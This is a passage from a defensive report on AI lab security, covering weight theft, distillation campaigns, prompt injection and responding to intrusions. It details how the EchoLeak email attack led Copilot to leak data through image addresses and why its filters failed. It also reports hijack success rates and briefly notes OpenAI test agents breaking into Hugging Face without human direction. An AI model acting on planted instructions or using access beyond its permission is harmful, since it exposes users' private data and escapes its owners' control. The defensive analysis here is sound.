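Even 93 days is not a safe margin against an adversary who can wait years. An intruder who first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size could copy them out in 23 days. A more patient intruder might use only a tenth of the link to avoid attention, and would then need about two and a half years to copy out the full file. The lab therefore has to base its limit on the smallest useful copy of the weights and on the combined capacity of every exit.

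Thiergart and colleagues let each lab set the exact limit. They suggest reducing the data that needs to leave, for example by sending totals instead of raw results or removing the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the lab still needs guards and the two-person rule.

A strict limit also blocks the lab's own traffic. Sites that train one model together must exchange very large updates, and under the draft any transfer above the limit must travel on encrypted disks. A courier who delivers a 1-terabyte disk in a day moves data as fast as a 93-megabit-per-second link. That might be enough for training methods that combine results once a day, but ordinary training combines them far more often.

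### Keeping secrets from the machine's owner

Labs that rent machines also have to consider the cloud company's administrators and anyone who takes over an administrator's account. Encryption normally protects data on disks and cables but not during use, because a processor has to decrypt numbers before it can multiply them. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping data encrypted until it reaches a protected part of the hardware, which neither the rest of the machine nor its administrator can read.

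Before sending the key that decrypts its weights, the lab asks the chip for an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the chip and the firmware it started with. If either is not what the lab expects, the lab withholds the key. Nvidia's version also gives each customer whole cards, which would prevent the shared-card attack in *GPUHammer*. But an attestation only identifies the firmware, so it will still be valid if that firmware has an undiscovered flaw.

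Thiergart and colleagues identify several gaps between current accelerators and what SL5 requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the server's main processor, so an attacker who compromises that processor may defeat both. Makers of commercial chips also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, although a state intelligence service might well attempt one.

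Even if a chip runs only signed code, an intruder can mount a composition attack by running approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The firmware could allow only approved sequences, or the lab could combine many small operations into a few large ones and check those. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, takes the first approach and also protects data without relying on the main processor. Chipmakers need years to add such features, so labs have to ask for them while the chip is still being designed.

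### Distant sites and other open problems

Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the strongest states, even with several encryption devices in a row. If none can, labs will have to train each model at one site or develop training methods that work with data carried by courier. They also leave open how much shielding the racks need, whether separate secure areas can safely share power and cooling, and whether approval by a company's own security chief is worth much without a government inspection. The draft contains no measures specifically against a misaligned model, though many of its defences against spies would also hinder one.

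In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads the task force, estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3. Thiergart said there was no time to move the chip supply chain to the United States, so other protections would have to compensate. Thiergart recommended radically simpler systems, since every added part gives an attacker another way in, and asked whether a lab at SL5 could keep running its models for users at all.

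The imaginary lab sells access to its model, so it cannot disconnect the model from the outside world. It can still ask its cloud company for dedicated machines, error correction, confidential computing and a separate network for the management controllers. It can also limit outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights. If 1,000 customers each receive 50 words a second at peak times, their replies would take up about 2.4 megabits per second. Those customers would not notice a limit of 3 megabits per second, but a thief would need at least a month to copy a terabyte.

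## Protecting deployed models and agents from copying and hijacking

A lab that has secured its staff, suppliers and machines still has to let customers use its model. An adversary can exploit that access without breaking into anything, by training a rival model on its answers or by planting text that makes an agent follow the adversary's instructions.

### What a copier gets

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The copier sends the teacher many questions, keeps the answers and fine-tunes the student to give similar ones. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

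A thief who steals the weights gets everything the model can do, including abilities the thief never thought to test. A copier gets only what the questions draw out, and needs a decent model to start from and chips to train it on. The size of the student also matters. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the scores of DeepSeek's R1 and of smaller Qwen models that learned from its answers:

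| Model | Parameters in use at a time | AIME (hard maths contest) | MATH (easier maths) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Large student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Medium student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Smallest student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student kept most of its teacher's score on the easier maths test, but on the science test it scored little above the 25% expected from guessing. A copier who reports only the maths result can make the copy look much closer to the original than it is. Epoch AI adds that distilled models are often worse at recalling facts. Reasoning well across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and error, and the copier has to pay for that.

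A student model is also unlikely to inherit its teacher's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In that respect, a distilled copy may be as dangerous as a stolen one within its narrower range of abilities.

### Sixteen million exchanges

In that February 2026 post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

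The accounts averaged under 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Some shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times, and the accounts sent thousands of near-identical prompts about the same few skills. Details attached to some requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

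On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation to six companies by adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), describes billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness does not mean the government directed the campaigns.

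Some of the agencies' dates conflict. They say DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek updated R1 and V3 later, so the agencies may simply have been careless with the dates, but the list is weak evidence of which models DeepSeek used to train each of its own.

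China rejects the accusation. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments, according to a US official in a Reuters investigation (republished as NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*). The day after the agencies' advisory, China's commerce ministry called the charges baseless and accused Washington of a double standard, because American developers have distilled Chinese models too, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026).

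Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. The stronger complaint is that the companies allegedly used false accounts to get the answers and breached terms that restrict using the outputs to build competing models.

### How much of the gap does copying explain?

The three American agencies call copying the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, and the official who described the Chengdu talks said Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that copying was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

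Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open Olmo 3 models, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that MiniMax and Moonshot collected 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That is enough to improve a model noticeably, since one stage of Olmo 3's training used about 20 billion tokens of such data. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible.

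The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. But Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, concludes from the timing of the two models that distilling Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3. Lambert argues that distillation is most useful for getting started in an unfamiliar field and matters less as labs rely more on reinforcement learning.

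Epoch AI estimates that distillation can reduce the computing power a company needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the disadvantage many Chinese labs face. It calls its evidence patchy.

Anthropic and the agencies have counted requests, but nobody outside the Chinese companies has measured how much those requests improved any model. A fair test would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers. Until someone publishes such a test, it is safer to call copying a useful shortcut than the main reason their models improved. The counts could also be too low, because they leave out undetected campaigns.

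The size of the effect probably also varies by company. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs copy because they lack good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. If so, better defences would slow an independent lab like Moonshot more than a large technology company like Alibaba.

### What the defences cost honest customers

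The mildest defence is to check who is opening an account. Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because copiers most often posed as these users. Honest students and new companies now have to provide more proof, though they tend to have the least paperwork. A determined copier can still rent access from someone who passed the check.

Providers can also look for suspicious patterns of use. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) summarises the agencies' warning signs, which include nonstop use, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) notes that large businesses that automate their work can produce some of the same signs, so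 volume alone proves little. If a provider has 10 million honest accounts and wrongly flags one in 1,000, it will flag 10,000 honest customers.

The most contentious part is how to treat those customers. The agencies suggest that providers give suspected copiers subtly altered answers or quietly switch them to a weaker model. The Next Web objects that honest customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know. The advice is plainly bad for the imaginary lab, which sells its model to hospitals, because a doctor relying on a secretly weakened model could harm a patient. The lab should slow or suspend suspicious accounts openly and let customers appeal, even though this alerts a real copier.

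Altering answers may not work very well anyway. Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine such defences by having a model with 7 billion parameters learn from 10,000 answers by a 14-billion-parameter one. This table gives the student's scores under the strongest version of three defences:

| Defence | Student's maths score | Student's programming score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% |
| Reword every answer | 69.4% | 90.2% |
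| Replace 30% of answers with wrong ones | 66.6% | 93.9% |
| Remove the reasoning and give only the answer | 31.4% | 93.9% |

Rewording gave no protection. Deliberate errors barely hurt the student, but they cut the teacher's own maths score by almost a quarter, which would mean lower quality for paying customers. Only removing the reasoning substantially hurt the student, and only in maths. It may have done little harm in programming because a finished program already contains the logic that a student needs to learn. Unfortunately, MiniMax mostly wanted programming and tool use from Claude.

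Jiang tested one pair of related models, and the simulated copier did not try to filter out bad answers. A real copier would probably do better. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, a 2026 paper on how to test such defences, calls the field immature and criticises tests that ignore copiers who adapt.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google no longer return their models' reasoning in plain text, according to *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026). This hurts honest users because, as *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) notes, seeing the reasoning helps people judge whether to trust an answer. The protection is also incomplete. Anthropic caught DeepSeek asking Claude to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a completed answer.

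A provider can also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in the answers that carries over to a model trained on them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes ways to hide one in the original model's reasoning. A watermark need not make the answers worse, but it can only help prove copying after it has happened, and that proof is useful only if someone is willing to act on it.

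The imaginary lab can protect its model more easily than Anthropic can. It has about 1,000 customers, nearly all of them hospitals and drug companies, so it can sign a contract with each one, agree on a normal level of use and call when use jumps. A company with millions of anonymous subscribers can't do that. Its strongest option is to keep its best model for selected customers or for itself, but then nobody else can use it.

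### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. If a patient types a command to delete the database into the "name" box of a well-written booking system, the system treats it as a name, because it set its own database command before the patient's text arrived.

A language model receives the owner's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, with no separate place for text it should not obey, and predicts what should come next. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to ignore commands between them. This makes the model less likely to obey those commands, but the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and the trained behavior may fail when a command is worded unusually. A filter can't ban all commands either, because legitimate emails often contain them,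 such as "please send me the contract by Friday."

Prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker can plant text in an email, a web page, a shared document or even the description of a tool. A common standard for connecting agents to tools gives each tool a plain-language description, which the model trusts. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, warn that a malicious description can steer the agent. They call the hijacked agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none.

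### One email to Microsoft's assistant

The danger is greatest when one agent has private data, reads text from outsiders and can send information out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". An outsider can write text that instructs the agent to send them the private data. This kind of theft fails if any of the three is missing.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files, had all three. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw they called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an ordinary-looking email with instructions meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot about something else, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. It would then put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software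 loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains why three of Copilot's defences failed. A filter for planted instructions missed an email written as if to a human. Another filter removed links from answers but did not catch one way of writing them. The software loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that could fetch content from anywhere. Each defence depended on recognising something bad, and none removed Copilot's ability to combine a stranger's email with internal files.

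Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and knew of no customer who had been attacked. It began stripping such links and images from outside content and reportedly let customers restrict Copilot's use of outside messages. The restriction is the more durable fix because it works whatever an email contains, but it makes Copilot less useful, since much of an employee's work arrives from outside.

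OpenAI fixed a similar flaw in ChatGPT's research agent in August 2025. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that the agent sent its requests from OpenAI's own servers, so a victim's employer might have seen nothing unusual on its network or the employee's computer.

### How often hijacking works

Developers have made hijacking harder. In August 2025 Anthropic tried 123 attacks on a version of Claude that operates a web browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 11.2% of the time with them. By that November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 with newer safeguards. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the models have changed since, so the improvement is more informative than the exact figures.

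Even a low success rate per attempt can leave an agent exposed, because an attacker can easily send more emails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63%.

Attackers also adapt, so a defence's results against a fixed list of old attacks are a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most were originally reported to let almost no attacks through, but attacks designed for each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. A buyer should therefore ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and were free to change their attacks.

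CAISI's tests found large differences between American and Chinese models, which suggests that choosing a more resistant model is worthwhile. But an owner who can't get the hijacking rate to zero also has to limit what a hijacked agent can do.

### An insider that nobody can bribe

An agent with an account resembles an employee in that it holds passwords or tokens, can open confidential files and sends messages that colleagues trust. But it has no debts to exploit or relatives to threaten, and no competitor can offer it a job. It also has no hidden allegiance for a background check to find, unless somebody planted a backdoor during training.

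An agent is much easier to approach, though. A spy may spend months trying to recruit an engineer and risks being reported. Anyone who can get text in front of an agent can try at once, and the agent probably won't report the attempt to security. The spy can also rehearse on another copy of the same model until something works, and a message that fools one agent may fool every copy a company runs. If the message ends up in the agent's saved notes or in a shared document, each new copy that reads it starts work compromised.

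The two-person rule is weaker when two copies of one model approve each other's actions, because the same sentence may deceive both. The second approval should come from a person or from a simple program with fixed rules.

In other ways an agent is easier to manage than an employee. The owner can record everything it does, cut its access without causing offence, test it on 10,000 planted messages overnight and restart it from a clean copy.

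An agent can also break into a system without a spy directing it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, the public hub for models. The News International's *New details show how far the OpenAI hack went* (2026) reports that no human intervened.

### Taking permissions away from an office assistant

Suppose an employee at the imaginary lab has an AI assistant that reads email, searches the company's files and sends messages. An outsider emails it an instruction to find the lab's pricing plans and send them to an outside address. The security team considers removing each of these permissions in turn.

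| Permission removed | What an outsider can no longer do | What an outsider can still do | What the employee loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading email | Give the assistant instructions by email | Plant instructions in a shared file | Summaries of the inbox and help with replies |
| Searching files | Steal the pricing plans from the files | Steal private emails and their attachments | Answers based on company documents |
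| Sending messages | Have the assistant send out secrets or pose as the employee | Distort a summary, for instance with false bank details | Automatic replies |

Removing the assistant's file search protects less than it seems to, because an inbox holds both outsiders' text and private information. Removing its ability to send email protects most against theft and limits the assistant least, since it can still write drafts for the employee to send. But the team also has to stop the email program from loading images or web addresses that the assistant writes. Otherwise the assistant can still send information out through them, as Copilot did.

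The team could limit a permission rather than remove it completely. For example, it could let the assistant message colleagues freely but require the employee's approval for messages to anyone outside the company. If the assistant sends 50 messages a day and the employee spends 20 seconds checking each, approval takes about 17 minutes a day, and the employee will soon start clicking "yes" without reading. If only five of the messages go outside the company, checking those takes less than two minutes. Messages to colleagues still carry some risk, because a colleague's assistant may read them and follow a planted instruction they contain.

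Another possibility is to split the job between two assistants. The first reads outside email but can't open files or send anything. It fills in a short form with the sender, the date and one of ten fixed categories, such as "invoice" or "meeting request". The second sees the form and the company's files but never the email. A planted instruction can make the first assistant choose the wrong category, but the form has no room for a command. The employee loses an assistant that can read a customer's complaint and look up the answer in one step. If the team adds a free-text box to get that back, planted instructions can pass through it.

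A program outside the model has to enforce all these limits. An instruction such as "never email strangers" is part of the same text sequence as any message an attacker plants, and that message can lead the model to ignore the instruction. A mail server that rejects unapproved addresses would still block the email.

The vendor can apply the same approach to the hospital's chatbot, which has the whole dangerous combination because it reads what patients type, opens their records and sends text messages. The vendor can limit the chatbot to the signed-in patient's file and have the text-message service accept only the phone number already in that file. Someone who hijacks the chatbot from their own account could then send only their own details to their own phone. The chatbot would still book appointments, but patients who change their number would have to call the hospital.

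## Detecting a penetration and responding to it

Suppose all these limits have failed, and an adversary has hidden, continuing access to the imaginary lab through a person, an account or a component. Counterintelligence officers call this a penetration. The adversary wants to keep its access, so it breaks nothing and demands no ransom, and the lab has to go looking for the penetration.

### Logs, decoys and marked copies

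The lab can start by comparing the files people open with those their jobs require. If a recruiter's account reads training code at three in the morning, somebody may well have stolen the account. The comparison is much less effective against an engineer who steals only the files they use every day. Most alarms will concern honest staff, because spies are rare and people often change projects.

Decoys produce fewer false alarms. A decoy is a file, account or password that no real task requires, so nobody has a good reason to touch it. Suppose the lab hides 10 decoys among 990 real files, and an intruder copies 100 of the 1,000 at random. The intruder has about a 90% chance of missing any particular decoy, so:

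Chance of taking at least one decoy = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

An intruder who copies only five random files has about a 5% chance of taking a decoy, and an engineer who knows which files are real has almost no chance of taking one. Decoys therefore work best against strangers who have to search.

Backup programs, search tools and AI assistants also open files indiscriminately. The lab can exempt them from the alarm, but then an intruder who hijacks one won't set it off either. Decoy passwords are more reliable, because a program may read one by accident but will seldom try to log in with it. A thief who stole Amazon credentials through LiteLLM was testing them within hours, so a decoy among them might have given a victim its first warning.

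Marked documents can help show whose copy leaked. Elon Musk said in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff the same email with different patterns of one or two spaces between sentences. Eight such gaps allow 2⁸ = 256 versions, enough to give each of the lab's 200 employees a different one. If the leaked extract contains only three of the gaps, about 25 employees will share its pattern. Retyping the text removes the marks, and two recipients can spot them by comparing copies. Even a perfect match identifies only the copy, which somebody may have stolen from its owner.

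Some penetrations are discovered only because an informant reveals them. The FBI spent years suspecting Brian Kelley, an innocent CIA officer, of spying for Russia. In 2000 it bought a file from a former Russian intelligence officer, and its contents pointed to an FBI agent, Robert Hanssen.

A rival that seems to know the lab's secrets is another clue, but a weak one in AI, where researchers read the same papers and often reach the same idea independently. A shared mistake is better evidence. If a rival's training code contains a pointless setting that one of the lab's engineers typed by accident, the match is probably not a coincidence.

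| Method | Best at finding | Misses | Common false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs compared with job needs | Stolen accounts, sudden bulk copying | A spy who stays within their job | A new project |
| Decoy files and passwords | Strangers searching for secrets | An insider who knows the real files | Backup software or an AI assistant |
| Marked documents | The copy that leaked | Retyped or reworded text | An innocent owner of a stolen copy |
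| Tips | Spies who leave no technical trace | Anyone whom no informant knows about | Grudges, or a planted accusation |
| Rivals who know too much | Thefts that left no trace inside the lab | Secrets the thief uses quietly | Independent discovery |

### Expel, watch or deceive

A lab that expels an intruder as soon as it finds them stops the loss through that route. But if the intruder has three accounts and the lab closes only one, the intruder learns that somebody is looking and may hide better in the other two. Watching the intruder for a short time first can reveal the other accounts, so that the lab can close all three together. Watching for longer may also reveal accomplices and aims.

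In 1986 Clifford Stoll, an astronomer who managed computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California, investigated a 75-cent error in the accounts and found an intruder. He chose to watch the intruder for most of a year, recording what the man typed. Stoll invented a set of files about missile defence to keep him connected long enough for engineers to trace the call. The trace led to Markus Hess in Hanover, who belonged to a group that sold what it found to the Soviet KGB. A man in Pittsburgh wrote to request documents that existed only in Stoll's decoy files, so somebody had passed on their contents.

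While Stoll watched, the intruder tried about 450 other computers and got into more than 30. Stoll warned some of the owners, but gathering evidence this way still put other people at risk.

How long a lab can safely watch an intruder depends on what the intruder is doing. The outgoing data limit suggested earlier for the servers holding the weights would let a thief remove only about 3% of a one-terabyte file a day, so the lab could watch for a few hours and still stop most of the theft. A thief could copy out a training recipe in under a second, and by the time anyone noticed, the lab would have little left to protect except other secrets. If the intruder is copying patients' records or changing a chatbot's advice, the lab should stop the intruder immediately, because the patients have not agreed to take part in an investigation.

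After staff found Alfozan's recorder, OpenAI allegedly secretly installed a camera and caught him returning to the device. This was about as low-risk as monitoring gets, because the company could stop using the room for sensitive meetings.

The lab's third choice is to feed the intruder false material. This can waste the adversary's time and make them doubt everything else they have stolen, but the false material may also fool the lab's own staff. One of the lab's coding agents might find a false training recipe in a search, and would treat it as genuine. The lab would have to keep the recipe where only the intruder's account could reach it, tell very few people about it, and record when to delete it. The lab should never plant false medical facts or safety results.

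### The Farewell case

The best-known technological deception of the Cold War began with Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer in the department that collected Western technology. In 1981 he started passing documents to French intelligence, which gave him the code name Farewell. The roughly 4,000 documents he supplied identified more than 200 officers collecting technology abroad and showed what Moscow had obtained and what it still wanted. President François Mitterrand told President Ronald Reagan about the source in July 1981.

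Gus Weiss, a White House official, described the American response in a CIA journal in 1996. In January 1982 Weiss proposed letting the Soviets keep acquiring items from their shopping list, but altering them first so that they would pass inspection and fail later. According to Weiss, altered chips reached Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. After this period of watching and deception, France expelled 47 Soviet officials in April 1983, and other Western countries expelled more. The Soviet authorities executed Vetrov for treason.

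The documents and the expulsions are well established. The evidence for damage in Soviet factories depends heavily on the account of Weiss, who devised the plan and had reason to judge it favorably.

The pipeline explosion is much more doubtful. Thomas Reed, another former official, wrote in the 2004 memoir *At the Abyss* that sabotaged control software caused a three-kiloton explosion in Siberia in the summer of 1982. Nobody has published a Soviet record or physical evidence of it. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the region, remembered only a smaller explosion that April, which he blamed on poor construction. Weiss's article mentions the turbines but no explosion. The timing is also tight, because the Soviets would have had to acquire, install and start using the altered software within months of Weiss's proposal.

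Even without the explosion, the case shows that deception depends heavily on intelligence. The Americans knew what the KGB wanted because they had its list. A lab that finds an intruder in its network usually doesn't know who sent them or how they check what they steal, so it should rarely try deception without a government's help.

### Making stolen data less useful

A lab can also prepare its data in case of theft. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested this on knowledge graphs, which are databases that store facts as links, such as "this drug blocks this protein". A company can connect a graph to a language model, which looks up the relevant links before answering. A drug company's graph may hold years of research, and a thief can run a copy in private, where the owner will never see a watermark.

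The AURA system first finds a small set of entries that together touch every link in the graph. It attaches plausible false facts to those entries and gives every item an encrypted tag marking it as true or false. The owner's software uses a secret key to remove the false facts before the model reads them. A thief without the key gets the true and false facts together.

A thief's model gave wrong answers to about 95% of the questions that a model could answer correctly with the clean graph. The owner's system gave the same answers as before and took 1% to 14% longer. The researchers' strongest cleaning attack removed about a fifth of the false facts, and the thief's model then got 82% wrong. They had trained the cleaning tool on the original graph, an advantage no real thief would have.

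The protection works only if the key stays secret. Wang and colleagues assume that it does, but an insider who can copy the graph may also be able to copy the key. If the filter failed, the owner's users would get false facts. The imaginary lab might accept that risk for early drug research, where scientists check results in experiments, but not for a system that answers patients' questions.

Protecting a model's answers is harder, because honest customers have no secret key. In antidistillation sampling, the provider runs a small stand-in for the copier's model and estimates which words would harm it in training. At each step, the provider's model chooses its next word using:

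Adjusted score = usual score + strength × estimated harm to the copier's model

If the provider sets the defense's strength to zero, the answers are unchanged. As the strength rises, both models get worse, but the copier's does so faster. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* describes results in which a setting that cut the original model's accuracy by about 20% cut the copier's by about 40%, to below its level before copying. A provider with paying customers is unlikely to accept that much loss of accuracy in its own model.

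It can also make the reasoning unreadable. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that some answers were still correct but their reasoning switched languages or broke into meaningless fragments. They instead train a small add-on for the original model in advance, penalizing it for straying far from the model's normal wording. They report that this made copying much less successful with almost no loss in the original model's performance.

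Other defences can also look considerably stronger than they are if they are tested only against a copier that doesn't adapt its training to them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that rewritten reasoning cut a student model's score on a hard general-knowledge test to about 10%, close to guessing. In *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), changes of style still harmed the student after an older paraphrasing program had reworded the text. But *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested two defences against a student that adjusted its training to them, and this student scored 15.7 and 12.7 percentage points higher than one whose owner had only filtered out visibly damaged reasoning.

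The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies they accuse of copying models run quality tests on the answers they receive to detect such countermeasures. The agencies also recommend telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a provider changes its model's answers, according to Help Net Security. Otherwise an evaluator could publish a safety result for a version of the model that ordinary customers never see.

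### What to write off after a penetration

After stopping an intruder, the lab works out what the adversary now knows and what the intruder may have changed. It begins with the earliest date the intruder could have had access, which may be long before anyone noticed. In Ding's case, 19 months passed between the first upload and its discovery. The lab then assumes that the adversary knows everything the intruder could have read from that date on, unless logs that the intruder could not alter show otherwise.

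The response depends on what the intruder took. The lab should replace stolen passwords and keys even if there is no sign that anyone has used them, as LiteLLM's uncancelled key showed. It cannot take back a stolen training method, but it may decide to stop restricting the method inside the company if no other adversary matters, since the restrictions still slow its own engineers. If the intruder took customers' data, the lab has to tell the people affected and perhaps a regulator. European law generally allows 72 hours to notify the regulator.

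A thief who has stolen a model's weights can practise tricks against its safeguards on a private copy, and some will also work on the version that customers use. The lab should therefore add protections outside the model, such as limits on what its tools can do. If the intruder read the lab's private safety tests or its methods for finding backdoors, the lab should replace those too, because an adversary can train a model to pass a test they have seen.

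The lab can keep using a model that an intruder has copied, but it may have to discard one that an intruder has altered. Since no test can rule out tampering, the decision depends on training records that the intruder could not reach. The lab can keep the model if the fingerprints in those records still match the files and no one could have tampered with the files before the fingerprints were taken. Otherwise, it should go back to a checkpoint from before the intruder could have had access. If a dataset's record is broken, the lab should collect the data again or go back to an earlier copy.

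Labs use models to write training data, grade answers and produce code, so a compromised model may also have influenced several others. The lab has to trace all of them, including any smaller model distilled from the compromised one.

A lab doesn't need to be certain that its model was tampered with before it acts. Suppose repeating part of the training costs $2 million and a poisoned medical model would cause $100 million of harm. The lab should then repeat the training whenever the chance of tampering is above 2%. Money can't fully compensate an injured patient, which is a reason to set the threshold even lower.

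| Discovery | First action | Watch or deceive? | What to write off |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer has copied documents to a personal account | Save the logs and read the full transfer history before any interview | Watch briefly if the engineer can no longer reach worse secrets; use marked copies to find the recipient | Every document copied, and anything else the engineer could read unless reliable logs rule it out |
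| A thief has a working credential | Cancel it, along with every other credential on the same machine | Leave a decoy credential in its place and watch who tries it | Everything the credential could open since its exposure |
| Someone may have tampered with training | Stop the run, block new releases and take affected models out of risky uses | Study an isolated copy, never the version customers use | Models and data without a clean record, and everything built from them |

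### James Angleton's mole hunt

Investigators can do serious harm without finding a spy. Before James Angleton ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, he trusted and regularly lunched with Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer in Washington, who was a Soviet agent.

In December 1961 Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected and told the CIA that the KGB had an agent inside the agency. He also warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. When another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected in 1964 and contradicted parts of Golitsyn's account, Angleton and several colleagues thought this confirmed the warning. The CIA imprisoned Nosenko for more than three years without trial. It later cleared him and hired him as a consultant, though Tennent Bagley, an officer who had handled his case, still believed he was a plant.

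Angleton's staff examined about 40 CIA officers, 14 of them closely, and found no mole among them. One investigator, Ed Petty, eventually concluded that the mole was Angleton. Several innocent people lost promotions or their jobs, and Congress later passed a law allowing the agency to compensate them. Work against the Soviet Union also suffered, because officers distrusted the sources they were supposed to recruit.

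The search was reasonable at first, since the KGB did recruit Western officials. It went wrong when no evidence could count against the theory. The investigators took a defector's testimony as support whether it confirmed or contradicted Golitsyn's account. The theory also helped the KGB almost as much as a deliberate deception could have.

The CIA then seems to have become too trusting of its own officers. One of them, Aldrich Ames, began selling secrets to the KGB in 1985, and at least ten Soviet sources died as a result. The agency did not catch him until 1994, even though he had paid $540,000 in cash for a house. Memories of Angleton's hunt were one reason his colleagues were slow to suspect him.

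The lab can guard against both mistakes by writing down, before it questions anyone, what evidence would clear the suspect and what would justify going further. Someone who did not build the case should review it on a fixed date. The lab should be just as disciplined when it suspects a model. If it threw away months of training after every anonymous hint, an adversary could sabotage its work by sending hints.

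### Government help, and why a lab may not ask for it

A lab cannot subpoena a bank or ask a foreign service about an employee. The White House's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the defence and energy departments, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with willing companies. Besides sharing threat intelligence and helping to vet staff, the partners may run joint red-team exercises, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. They may also do security research that companies cannot do alone and give AI companies the kind of technical support that defence contractors get.

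The word "may" leaves the agencies free to form a partnership without offering any particular kind of help. The order also does not name the FBI among the agencies that must form these partnerships, although a lab with a suspected spy would still have to call the FBI, which investigates spies inside the United States.

Some of this work is public. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published their warning about distillation, urging AI companies, cloud providers and resellers to compare evidence. In October the NSA (2026) helped issue ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. The practices concern agents that act outside their user's intent, but the same preparations would help against a spy, since both can involve copied data and compromised systems.

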